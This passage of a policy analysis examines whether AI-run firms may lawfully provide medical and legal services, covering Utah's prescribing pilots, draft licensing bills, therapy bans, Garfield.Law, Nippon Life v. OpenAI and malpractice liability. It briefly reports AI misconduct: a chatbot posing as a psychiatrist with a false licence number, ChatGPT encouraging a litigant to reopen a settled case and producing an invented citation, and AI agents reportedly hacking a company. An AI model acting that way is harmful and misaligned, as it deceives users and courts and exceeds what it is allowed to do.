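The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that practising doctors had vetted the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also told the board that it should have acted in a public meeting and that its role was advisory.

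The North Carolina dental board could order its members' cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth, until the courts intervened, but Utah's medical board could only ask for Doctronic to be stopped. The agency with the power to enforce the licensing law had agreed not to use it, so doctors lost some of the protection that licensing gave them without the legislature voting on Doctronic itself.

The underlying disagreement is about what renewing a prescription involves. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew routine prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, software that asks about side effects at every renewal may be more careful than much of current practice, even if it falls short of what the board describes. But the software depends heavily on what patients tell it. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Newsweek that a blood test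 might show that a patient needs a different dose or should stop taking the drug.

In the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials examined in May whether Doctronic should need access to records from a patient's regular doctor. The slides for the medical board list better requirements for health records among the changes to the pilot.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which does not make money from prescriptions, backed the board's call for suspension. That makes it harder to dismiss the board's letter as doctors defending their income. The state has since let a working group of board members comment on new proposals before officials approve them, although the group still has no veto. It will have many to review, since the slides mention about 40 proposals for new pilots.

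### From renewals to new prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system start treatment. Nolla Health's system may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels for it. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. It must also turn away or refer minors, patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne.

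Doctors' checks loosen in three stages, as they do at Doctronic. At first, two independent Utah doctors must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. To reach the second stage, the system's decisions must match doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and it must never miss a condition that should have made it stop. Doctors then review its prescriptions weekly, after they have been issued. In the third stage, they audit at least 10% each month. A serious injury or system failure returns the service to full review.

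Bruce describes somewhat lighter terms, under which a single doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients, those for the next 400 are reviewed after they are issued, and a weekly sample is reviewed from then on. On either account, Nolla could be prescribing without a doctor's prior approval after a few hundred cases. That would be the clearest case yet of an AI service doing a doctor's work by itself, though only for a mild skin condition.

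Acne is a sensible place to start, because the wrong cream does limited harm and the patient can see whether it works. AI is gaining authority one narrow task at a time, as nurse practitioners did, but much faster. Utah went from prescription renewals to first prescriptions in nine months. It has also approved two more renewal services, from Legion Health and August AI, and a physical therapy service from Expect Fitness.

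The shortage of clinicians gives supporters a strong argument. Up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to mental health care, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy, which approved Legion's service for renewing psychiatric prescriptions. Comparing the service with a careful doctor is less relevant if patients would otherwise get no care. Such a service would also take few patients from human-run practices, at least until it expanded into places with plenty of doctors.

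*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large established health systems, Intermountain and the University of Utah Health, have joined startups in the experiment. A hospital with doctors, patients and a known name may be better placed than a startup to profit from relaxed rules.

### Utah's draft law would make the sandbox the only way in

On November 24, 2026, the office and State Representative Dave Shallenberger posted a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. The draft sorts medical AI into three classes by what a system does before a clinician decides, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an article in a newsletter on AI in health care.

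An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but no clinical action follows until a licensed provider decides on it. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a clinician assessing the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient.

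Doctronic's pilot seems to pass through all three classes. The software is assistive while a doctor properly checks every renewal. It would become directive once renewals went out before the review, and autonomous once doctors reviewed only a sample.

The draft would allow directive and autonomous systems to operate in Utah only under a sandbox agreement. These agreements currently last 12 months, and the office can extend them twice by 12 months each, so a company would have three years at most unless the legislature changed those limits too. This would give human-run practices some protection from autonomous rivals, because investors don't like to back a business that depends on a permission officials can withdraw at will. The draft would also make whoever controls such a system liable for malpractice in the same way as a health care provider.

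The draft would also protect clinicians by barring hospitals from making the use of an AI tool a condition of employment. A doctor could therefore refuse to use the software, though a hospital might still find reasons to promote doctors who see more patients with its help. The office says the text is not final and has asked for comments.

### A licence for the company

The Cicero Institute wants to remove the need for a human licence holder. Its model bill for state legislatures, the AI Clinical Services Act (version 2.1, September 2026), would let states license companies to deliver care through AI, as a new type of health care provider. The most advanced of these companies could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human involved in individual cases, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

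The state would have 90 days to decide on a company's application. If it missed that deadline, the company would automatically receive a two-year provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The company would then get a full licence if its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

Restricting the company afterwards would be much harder than licensing it. Any rule that materially narrowed what AI providers may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor. On a board of nine, for example, four members could block a restriction that the other five wanted. No other licensing board could stop people from relying on the service, so a medical board would have even less power than Utah's medical board has now. Each company would name a doctor as medical director, but the bill would shield that doctor from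 automatic professional liability for what the AI did.

Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) defends the two-thirds rule as "anti-protectionism", meant to base decisions on safety data and not on "professional turf wars". It compares AI to telemedicine and nurse practitioners, which the law gradually accepted. The concern about protectionism has some merit, because licensees control most licensing boards. But a licence granted because an agency missed a deadline isn't based on safety data either, and an overworked agency with 40 applications might miss quite a few deadlines.

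The two-thirds rule also replaces one bias with another. Azra Bihorac, who publishes Nonalgorithmic, points out that the bill condemns rules that serve the professions' economic interests, while its own provisions serve those of AI companies.

Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2026, but neither state passed them. This is only weak evidence about the bill's prospects, since few model bills pass on the first attempt. The idea may well return in 2027. ALEC, a national group that promotes model laws among conservative state legislators, has a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* that includes the same new type of provider.

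### What doctors are prepared to concede

The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organization, objected to Utah's pilot when it launched. It said the system lacked full clinical context and that AI was better used to support doctors than to replace them, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. By October 2026, however, the association had published a framework for AI systems that take over clinical functions. Under this framework, a system would earn authority through evidence and keep it by continuing to perform well.

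A footnote in the framework explains that "licensure" means permission for an AI system to work in a defined clinical role, not a licence to practise medicine. In November the AMA set out its new policy on who can hold a physician's licence in an article titled *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

A physician's licence covers nearly all of medicine, so a newly qualified doctor may legally treat acne, depression or a broken wrist. An authorized AI function might cover only acne, and the company would need new evidence for each addition, which would slow AI companies down. A licence also binds a person whom a board can question and discipline, as Bihorac notes, whereas the Cicero bill would bind a company and leave the decision to software.

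Still, the association's position protects the title of physician better than it protects physicians' work. If regulators authorized enough separate functions, an AI-run clinic could handle most routine visits without any AI holding a medical licence. Doctors would keep the rare, complex and dangerous cases, but these would not bring in enough money to support a typical family practice.

Utah has not ruled out going further than the association wants. The slides for its medical board list four possible long-term models for regulating medical AI. Under one, which resembles a physician's licence, the federal government would evaluate the system's training, and the state would then monitor the system during a "digital residency", much as new doctors are supervised in a hospital.

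### Medicare could pay for autonomous AI

A right to treat patients is worth less if insurers won't pay for the treatment. Doctronic avoids this problem by charging patients a few dollars, but that would not work for expensive care. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, is the most important payer for many practices. Its rules are generally written for services provided by a person or by an institution with human staff.

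Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, released a draft bill in October 2026 under which Medicare would try out payments for AI systems that do clinical work without a clinician. The bill is at an early stage, and comments on it were due on December 1. Utah's draft law would confine such AI to the state's sandbox.

Unless Congress also overrode state licensing law, Medicare could pay for autonomous AI only in states that allowed it, and little is allowed today outside Utah's pilots. But Medicare payment would give other states a reason to allow it, and a governor whose state has too few doctors might then give less weight to the medical board's objections. There is some precedent, since federal money has influenced states' decisions on certificates of need.

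### States moving the other way

Tanner reports that legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them by the end of July. Many have nothing to do with competition. Those that bar AI from a whole line of work mostly concern therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

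Illinois and Nevada laws from 2025 show how such a ban works. In Illinois, only a licensed professional may provide therapy, according to *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements* (Helms, 2025), a memo for a California licensing board. A therapist there may use AI to schedule appointments and send bills and, if the client consents, to keep notes or track progress, but AI may not conduct the therapeutic conversation. Nevada forbids companies to program an AI system to do a mental health professional's work or to present it as a therapist. Human therapists there may use AI only for administrative tasks.

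These laws protect therapists much better than a rule requiring a doctor's name on a prescription protects doctors. A licensed person must be present for the whole session, so a firm needs roughly as many therapists as it did before. But an AI system could still run the firm, and even decide how many clients each therapist sees in a day, and the firm would keep whatever it saved on management.

A ban on therapy by software is also hard to apply to chatbots that nobody sells as therapy. Utah's AI office found that residents were already turning to chatbots for mental health support, at hours and prices that no clinic could match. Utah responded with a 2025 law that requires such chatbots to disclose that they are not human and limits what their makers can do with personal information. Someone in Illinois who would rather not pay for a therapist can still confide in a general chatbot, and a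 regulator would struggle to say when the conversation became therapy. Human-run practices could therefore lose clients to chatbots even under the strictest of the seven laws.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania's medical board used the ordinary ban on unlicensed practice to sue Character.AI, a company whose users can create chatbots with their own personalities. In May 2026 the board asked a court to order the company to stop practising medicine without a licence. A state investigator had talked to a chatbot described as a "doctor of psychiatry", which had already had more than 45,000 interactions with users. The chatbot offered to assess the investigator's mental health and gave a false medical licence number, according to MGM Law's *Curb Your AI* (2026).

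The facts make this an attractive case for the board, but they may also limit what it settles. A court could object to the fake licence number and the title of doctor without deciding whether a chatbot that discloses that it is software may assess someone's mental health. California addressed the pretence directly in 2025 with AB 489, which forbids companies to let an AI system imply, through certain terms or letters, that it is a licensed health care provider.

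Rules against impersonation protect patients, but they do very little to protect a human-run practice from a competitor that discloses that it is AI. Doctronic, for example, must already tell patients that they are dealing with AI before it considers a renewal. If the Pennsylvania court instead held that a chatbot practises medicine without a licence when it assesses a patient, whatever it calls itself, the ruling would also apply to competitors that disclose that they are AI.

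### California keeps clinicians in charge of judgement

California's legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom several bills on medical AI in 2026. He signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing work reserved to a licence holder. The law also requires health facilities and practices to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians keep their independent professional judgement when AI advises them. He also signed SB 503, which deals with bias in AI tools that advise clinicians.

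Newsom vetoed two other bills on September 30, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). SB 903 would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Newsom thought its restrictions were too broad because a professional would have had to approve even routine screening decisions. AB 2575 would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an AI system. He objected that it would have left the state's Labor Commissioner to decide questions of medical standards.

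The second veto weakens AB 1979 more than it might appear to. Clinicians have a formal right to independent judgement, but an employer that has bought an AI system may expect them to follow it. A doctor who overrides the system 30 times a week and sees fewer patients as a result might worry about losing the job. Existing employment law may offer some protection, but the more specific protection did not become law.

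AB 1979 also places its duties on health facilities, clinics, doctors' offices and group practices, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. Those are mostly existing human-run organizations. A software company that treats patients directly and has no clinic might fall outside this law, and then only the older ban on unlicensed practice would stop it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will add paperwork for human-run practices while leaving such a company in much the same legal position as before.

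### How many doctors an AI-run practice would need

An AI-run practice could comply with nearly all of these laws by hiring licensed people, so how much the laws protect human-run practices depends partly on how many licensed people it would need. Suppose a service renews 100,000 prescriptions a year and a full-time doctor works 1,800 hours a year. The visit and review lengths below are invented, but the differences are so large that the exact figures hardly matter.

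| What the doctor does | Hours a year | Full-time doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Sees every patient for 15 minutes | 25,000 | 13.9 |
| Reviews every renewal for 2 minutes | 3,333 | 1.9 |
| Reviews one renewal in ten for 2 minutes | 333 | 0.2 |
| Lends a name to the prescription | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

The number of doctors needed falls most before the AI has any autonomy. Replacing visits with two-minute reviews, which Doctronic's first phase already allows, cuts the number from fourteen to two. Many human-run practices probably renew prescriptions about as quickly, so they don't employ fourteen doctors either. Reviewing only a sample then removes most of the remaining work. The service then needs a doctor for about one day a week, and it would have little trouble replacing one who refused to cooperate.

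The therapy bans sit near the top of the table because a licensed person has to do the core of the work. AB 1979 could sit there or much lower, depending on how carefully regulators check that clinicians really exercise their judgement. The Cicero bill would go at the bottom because it has one medical director for the whole company. Utah's pilots start in the second row and may move down.

Even the rules in the top row would let an AI system run a practice with fourteen doctors, and none of the bills passed or vetoed in 2026 would prevent it. Bans on the corporate practice of medicine restrict control mainly by requiring a doctor to own the practice, but the owner can let an AI-run management company run it. These laws mainly protect human-run practices from competitors that want to operate without licensed staff. To compete with an AI-run practice that employs doctors, a human-run practice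 has to rely on patients preferring it or on managing its doctors better.

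## Can an AI-run firm sell legal services?

In most US states, an AI-run firm faces two separate barriers to selling legal services. The ban on unauthorized practice reserves legal work for licensed lawyers. Other rules bar ordinary companies from practising law, and bar non-lawyers from owning a law firm or sharing its fees. Hiring a licence holder solves much of the problem for an AI-run clinic, but hiring lawyers overcomes only the first barrier for a legal business, because the company still could not lawfully sell a will that its lawyers had lawfully drafted.

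The ban on unauthorized practice covers far more than appearing in court. In Illinois, courts include preparing legal documents of all kinds and "all advice to clients" on legal matters, according to a complaint against OpenAI by the insurer Nippon Life (2026). Definitions this broad can cover even modest help. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes Upsolve, a nonprofit that trained volunteers to help people fill in New York's form for answering a debt-collection lawsuit. Upsolve asked a federal court to declare that the Constitution protected this advice as free speech. It won at first, but an appeals court threw out the ruling because the judge had applied the wrong test.

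LegalZoom, which sells automated legal documents, has faced claims of unauthorized practice in Missouri, North Carolina, California and New Jersey since 2011. In Missouri it compensated customers and changed how it did business. Curl and his co-authors take this history as evidence that the rules deter new kinds of provider, which seems right. But LegalZoom is still in business, so a company with enough money for lawyers can pay to deal with such claims and keep operating.

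### Lawyers against corporations

Lawyers have not always had exclusive rights to legal work. New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and Indiana extended it to every voter in 1851 (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). In Illinois, however, the Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed people from practising. In 1841 the state's supreme court refused a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, explaining that the restriction protected the litigant from the mistakes and ignorance of "pretenders".

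By the end of the century, lawyers faced stronger competition from corporations. Much legal work had moved from the courtroom into business transactions, and corporations were doing it without lawyers. Illinois responded in 1917 with the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, which bans corporations from providing legal services to customers.

A New York case from 1910 shows that lawmakers and judges of the time worried about more than incompetence. The Co-operative Law Company wanted to serve its customers through licensed lawyers, but the state's highest court ruled against it, mainly because the lawyers would have answered to the company instead of the client.

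That objection applies well to an AI-run firm, where software might decide how many clients a lawyer sees and when to advise them to settle. But the ownership rules leave the same gap as in medicine. Three partners who own a law firm could let an AI system run it and still comply, provided they met their professional duties to clients.

As in other licensed occupations, the rules could also protect lawyers' incomes. David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, acknowledges this risk in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026).

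### Arizona and Utah let in outside owners

Arizona abolished its restrictions on who may own a law firm and share its fees. Utah set up a regulatory sandbox for legal services, where a business can request a waiver of the ownership rules, the ban on unauthorized practice, or both. Investors could therefore own an AI-run firm in Arizona, but it would need lawyers to do the legal work. With a waiver in Utah, software could do that work, at least in principle.

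Curl and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2025 the number of authorized businesses rose from 19 to 136 in Arizona's programme and fell from 39 to 11 in Utah's. Lawyers and commerce groups had petitioned both states' supreme courts to restrict the programmes. Arizona's court left its programme alone. Utah has gone further than any other state in letting software practise medicine, but its court raised the eligibility requirements for the legal sandbox, even though the office running it had received only twenty complaints in total.

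Any business with outside owners may apply in Arizona, so the growth there does not show that AI-run firms are operating. Curl et al. identify no AI-run firm among the businesses authorized in either state. The best-documented attempt to sell legal services done mainly by AI is in England.

### Garfield.Law

England has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since the Legal Services Act 2007 took effect. It also requires authorization for less legal work than US states do. Anyone may sell general legal advice there, but a business needs authorization to conduct a client's lawsuit. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, founded the firm with money from private investors.

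The approval took eight months and came with conditions. The system may take a step only after the client approves it. It may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. The regulator, the SRA, holds named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance.

A client uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the claim is too old to bring and whether the debtor appears solvent, then offers to send a reminder for £2 or a formal letter threatening court action for £7.50, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. If the debtor doesn't pay, the system can file the claim, answer the defence and prepare the papers for trial. After filing, the firm collects the small fixed costs that court rules allow.

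In just over a year, clients started more than 600 claims, each worth between about £30 and £10,000, and the firm recovered or resolved more than £500,000. Almost all the claims settled before a hearing, according to Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026).

One claim that did not settle reached Wandsworth County Court on May 14, 2026 (Computer Weekly, *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, 2026). Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, was claiming £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business, which hired solicitors and made a counterclaim. She used Garfield to prepare the claim, the response to the counterclaim, four witness statements and the bundle of documents for the trial (Legal Futures, *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*).

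When Taquidir decided not to present the case herself, Young asked a set of barristers' chambers for the names of junior barristers. Taquidir chose Dominic Li, and Garfield instructed him shortly before the trial. The two sides disputed whether they had made an oral agreement and on what terms, so much depended on Li's cross-examination of the witnesses. After a three-hour hearing, the judge reserved judgment, then awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. Li called the AI-drafted documents "more than sufficient" for the trial, in Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026), but he also described advocacy as a fundamentally human exercise.

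### How far is Garfield AI-run?

Garfield's AI does most of the legal work, but people run the firm. Young and his colleagues set the prices, chose small debts as the first market and were considering claims over poor housing as the next. When it was approved, the firm had a team of about 15, including four solicitors and a barrister. Young was checking the documents in live claims himself and planned to check only a sample once he was confident in the results. Doctronic's renewal service in Utah is supposed to loosen its checks in a similar way.

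Requiring clients to approve each step does little to make the firm human-run. A client who approves a letter is acting as a customer, and most of Garfield's clients are probably worse at court procedure than the software is. The named solicitors matter more because a bad mistake could end their careers, which gives them a strong reason to look at what the system produces.

Even so, the conditions that the SRA announced concern the quality of the work and who is responsible for it. They would not obviously stop Garfield from letting an AI system set its prices or decide which markets to enter, as long as solicitors remained responsible. England has therefore gone a long way towards accepting AI-run legal services for which a licensed person takes responsibility.

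The firm may not have taken much work from human-run competitors so far. Young argues that Taquidir could not have afforded lawyers, so without Garfield there would have been no case and neither Li nor the other side's lawyers would have earned anything from it. That is plausible for a £7,000 debt. But Young also says that law firms see Garfield as a way to handle more small claims without recruiting staff, so some people in human-run firms may lose their jobs to the software even if the firms benefit.

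### Will AI make legal services cheaper?

Curl and colleagues argue that better AI will not by itself make it cheaper for people to get the legal results they want, for three reasons. The first is professional regulation. The second is that lawsuits are contests, so if both sides can produce twice as many documents for the same money, each may need twice as many to get the same result. The third is that judges, lawyers and clients still need time to read and decide.

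When documents went digital, searching became easier, but there was far more to search, and lawyers could run up an opponent's costs by demanding or handing over huge quantities of material. Large US companies reported that their average annual litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016. Neither figure isolates the effect of technology, and the evidence on causes is limited.

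Garfield's prices look like a counterexample. Taquidir, a freelancer who would otherwise have written off the debt, reportedly paid about £400 to recover £7,000. That is less than 6% of the debt, though it may not include everything she spent on the barrister. For her, legal services did become cheaper, and they produced a result as well as documents.

The case fits the argument better than it first appears. England had already changed its ownership rules, and its regulator was willing to spend eight months on one small firm, so AI did not achieve this "by default". Small debts are also a favourable place to start, because the rules are simple and many debtors pay when a creditor shows that suing is affordable. If debtors start using AI to send a plausible defence for £2, the £7.50 letter will lose some of its force. In Wandsworth, one side hired lawyers, the other then hired a barrister,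 and a judge had to spend three hours on a £7,000 dispute.

Garfield's low prices may not reflect its costs either. If each of the 600 claims had brought in £400, the total would have been £240,000, or £16,000 for each of the 15 people on the team. The real total is probably much lower, since most claims ended early. Investors may be covering the shortfall until the firm grows, as they did for ride-hailing companies.

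Expensive legal services would not necessarily keep human-run firms in business. If winning requires ever more documents, the firm that can produce them most cheaply has the advantage, and that firm is more likely to be AI-run. The third obstacle helps human-run firms more, because clients and judges may still want a person to explain a contract or argue a case. Young himself expects people to want human lawyers for larger claims.

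### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Garfield asked for permission to sell legal services, whereas ChatGPT already drafts legal documents for any user who requests them. A federal court in Chicago now has to consider whether OpenAI needs a licence to offer this.

The dispute began when Nippon Life stopped paying disability benefits to Graciela Dela Torre, who was insured through her employer. She sued, and settled in January 2024 by giving up all further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. According to the insurer, she uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her. The answer supported her suspicion, and she fired her lawyers. She then used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, which the court denied, and to pursue Nippon in a second lawsuit. Kalish counts more than 60 filings across the two cases,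 including one with an invented citation.

In March 2026 Nippon Life sued OpenAI, accusing it of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order permanently barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. In its motion, quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT "is not a person" and neither has nor uses any legal knowledge or skill. It also argues that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her cases was responsible for dealing with any bad arguments. OpenAI adds that its users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

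Nippon replied that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. It also argued that the way OpenAI trained the model showed an intention to interfere. To show that AI systems can act deliberately, it cited OpenAI's own report of AI agents hacking into another company. OpenAI answered that persistence is not the same as wanting an outcome.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help with legal work while calling it a mere predictor of words. The criticism is fair about legal knowledge, since it is hard to see how a system that can pass a bar exam uses none. But the argument about intent matters mainly for the claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement and abused the court process. On unauthorized practice, OpenAI's better argument is that Dela Torre was practising law for herself, which is legal, with the help of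 a product.

It is hard to say which kinds of legal help require a license. A book on how to file a lawsuit is legal, but Kalish notes that an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same advice as ChatGPT would clearly have broken the law. ChatGPT is a mass-market product like the book, but it responded to her particular case as the friend would. Legal researchers disagree about which comparison is better, and Curl and his co-authors find that they agree only that the law is currently unclear.

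Nippon may have made its task harder by suing under the Attorney Act, which was written for unlicensed individuals, instead of the later 1917 act on corporations, which seems a more obvious fit for OpenAI. The court could reject the claim for that reason and leave the larger question open. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that this is really a product liability case, so the court could also focus on how OpenAI built ChatGPT.

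The case was still pending in October 2026. If Nippon won the order it wants, chatbots might have to refuse tailored legal help to people in Illinois, and human-run law firms there would have much better protection. If the court instead accepted that software cannot practise law because it isn't a person, an AI-run firm with no lawyers on staff could sell court documents to people who represent themselves. Garfield needed named solicitors to offer a similar service in England.

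### Going to court without a lawyer

Federal law has let people represent themselves since 1789. Few used to try, because a complaint has to show that the court can hear the case and include enough facts to survive an early challenge. AI makes a complaint much easier to write, and nobody needs a licence because the customer is also the litigant.

For about two decades, people without lawyers brought roughly 11% of non-prisoner federal civil cases. That share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). The increase was mostly in simpler types of cases, such as civil rights and consumer credit, with very little in patents or securities fraud.

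Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers, though Kalish describes figures of this size as the share of filings by people without lawyers.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers only people without lawyers. It scored 12,842 complaints in two broad categories of case on three features common in AI-written text: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted their share. The remainder was 13.9% of the complaints that people wrote freely and 4.3% of those on standard court forms.

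All of these figures could be wrong in either direction. Detectors can mistake a person's even, formal sentences for a chatbot's, and they will probably miss someone who gets a legal strategy from AI and writes it up in their own words. Cohen-Sasson's estimate ranges from 10.3% to 15.4% depending on the cutoff. Shah and Levy's 18% represents only 36 complaints, with a margin of error of about 13% to 24%, and their archive contains too few cases from people without lawyers. Pangram's clean record on old complaints is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether people have since begun to write more like the chatbots they use.

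Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticizes the reliance on a proprietary detector that outsiders can't inspect. It also suggests that people are going to court without lawyers because the federal government has cut back enforcement of civil rights and consumer law. The cuts may explain some of the recent cases, but the rise began well before them.

AI seems to help people get into court more than it helps them win. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and Cohen-Sasson found no improvement in the win rate. The flagged complaints cited more law, so they may have looked stronger than they were. These results don't prove that AI made anyone's case worse, since people with weak claims, whom lawyers had turned away, may be more likely to use it. But they support the profession's warning that a layperson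 can't easily judge legal work.

Law firms have not clearly lost federal court work to this kind of self-help. After ChatGPT's release, average quarterly filings by people without lawyers were 2,271 higher than before, while filings through lawyers were 1,017 lower. Even if that whole drop came from people switching to representing themselves, it would explain less than half of the increase. Cohen-Sasson doubts that many people switched, because filings through lawyers began falling before ChatGPT in one of the two categories studied and rose in the other. Court records don't show work that lawyers lose outside court, such as when a tenant asks a chatbot about a lease instead of paying a lawyer for an hour.

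Unlike an individual, a company generally can't represent itself in a US federal court, so it has to hire a licensed lawyer to appear for it, however good its software is. This rule protects lawyers' role in some of their best-paid work, but it doesn't necessarily protect human-run law firms.

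## Does liability law favour human-run or AI-run organizations?

A firm that lawfully replaces its doctors or lawyers with software still has to pay for some of the harm it causes. Whether this liability protects its human-run rivals depends partly on how the law treats software errors.

### When software makes the mistake

Most claims against professionals are for negligence. An injured patient has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes this framework as common to the US and Germany. The test for breach is what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, so a doctor can make a harmful mistake without being negligent.

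An employer generally has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them carefully. For example, a hospital has to pay if one of its nurses harms a patient by carelessly giving the wrong dose.

Software is neither an employee nor a legal person, so this rule doesn't clearly apply when software gets the dose wrong. The patient may have to show that the company itself was careless, perhaps by buying an untested system or ignoring complaints. An AI-run clinic that had tested its software thoroughly could argue that it had taken reasonable care. It might then pay nothing for an error that a hospital would have had to pay for if a tired nurse had made it.

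Courts may not accept that argument. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. But a diagnosis is much harder to check than a fare rule, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that opaque AI systems make it difficult to establish what caused a clinical error.

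Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the maker was. The injured person must still prove the defect, and a product that sometimes fails isn't necessarily defective. When the complaint is about a product's design, many US courts ask whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

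US courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed in a case about a teenager's suicide. An AI-run clinic could argue that strict liability doesn't apply to it because it sells care, which is a service. A patient might still have a claim against the company that developed the software.

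Developers can sometimes avoid liability by leaving the final decision to a doctor. In an Alabama wrongful death case over software that screens for heart abnormalities, the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI says that in most states the health care provider is liable when an AI tool it uses goes wrong (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

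This gives AI companies a reason to sell software to human-run hospitals instead of competing with them. A company that supplies a hospital can often leave the hospital to pay for mistakes, but if it opened its own clinic, it would be liable as the provider. Anderson describes a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents.

### The safer firm pays less

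Liability can favour whichever firm makes fewer harmful errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that every such error leads to an award of $50,000. If people make one in 1,000 cases, awards cost a human-run firm an average of $50 a case. If AI makes one in 2,000, they cost an AI-run firm $25.

In the earlier example, with no legal protection, the human-run firm without AI spent $100 on a case and the AI-run firm spent $20. Adding the awards brings their costs to $150 and $45, so the gap widens from $80 to $105.

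The AI-run firm could make more harmful errors than its rival and still be cheaper. Its costs would reach its rival's $150 only if it made 2.6 harmful errors per 1,000 cases, 2.6 times the human rate. Liability therefore gives human-run firms that don't use AI little protection unless the AI is much worse than people.

A human-run firm that uses the same software has a better chance. It spent $30 a case, because human management cost $10 more than AI management. Its managers would earn back that $10 if they prevented one harmful error in every 5,000 cases, reducing harmful errors from five in 10,000 cases to three. Liability can therefore make human oversight profitable, provided the people doing it catch enough mistakes.

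Real payments can be much larger. The average payment in radiology malpractice cases from 2010 to 2025 was $344,197, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. At that average, the managers would need to prevent only one harmful error in about 34,000 cases. But many injured patients never sue. If only one harmful error in ten led to such a payment, the managers would need to prevent one error in about 3,400 cases.

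### One fault, many claims

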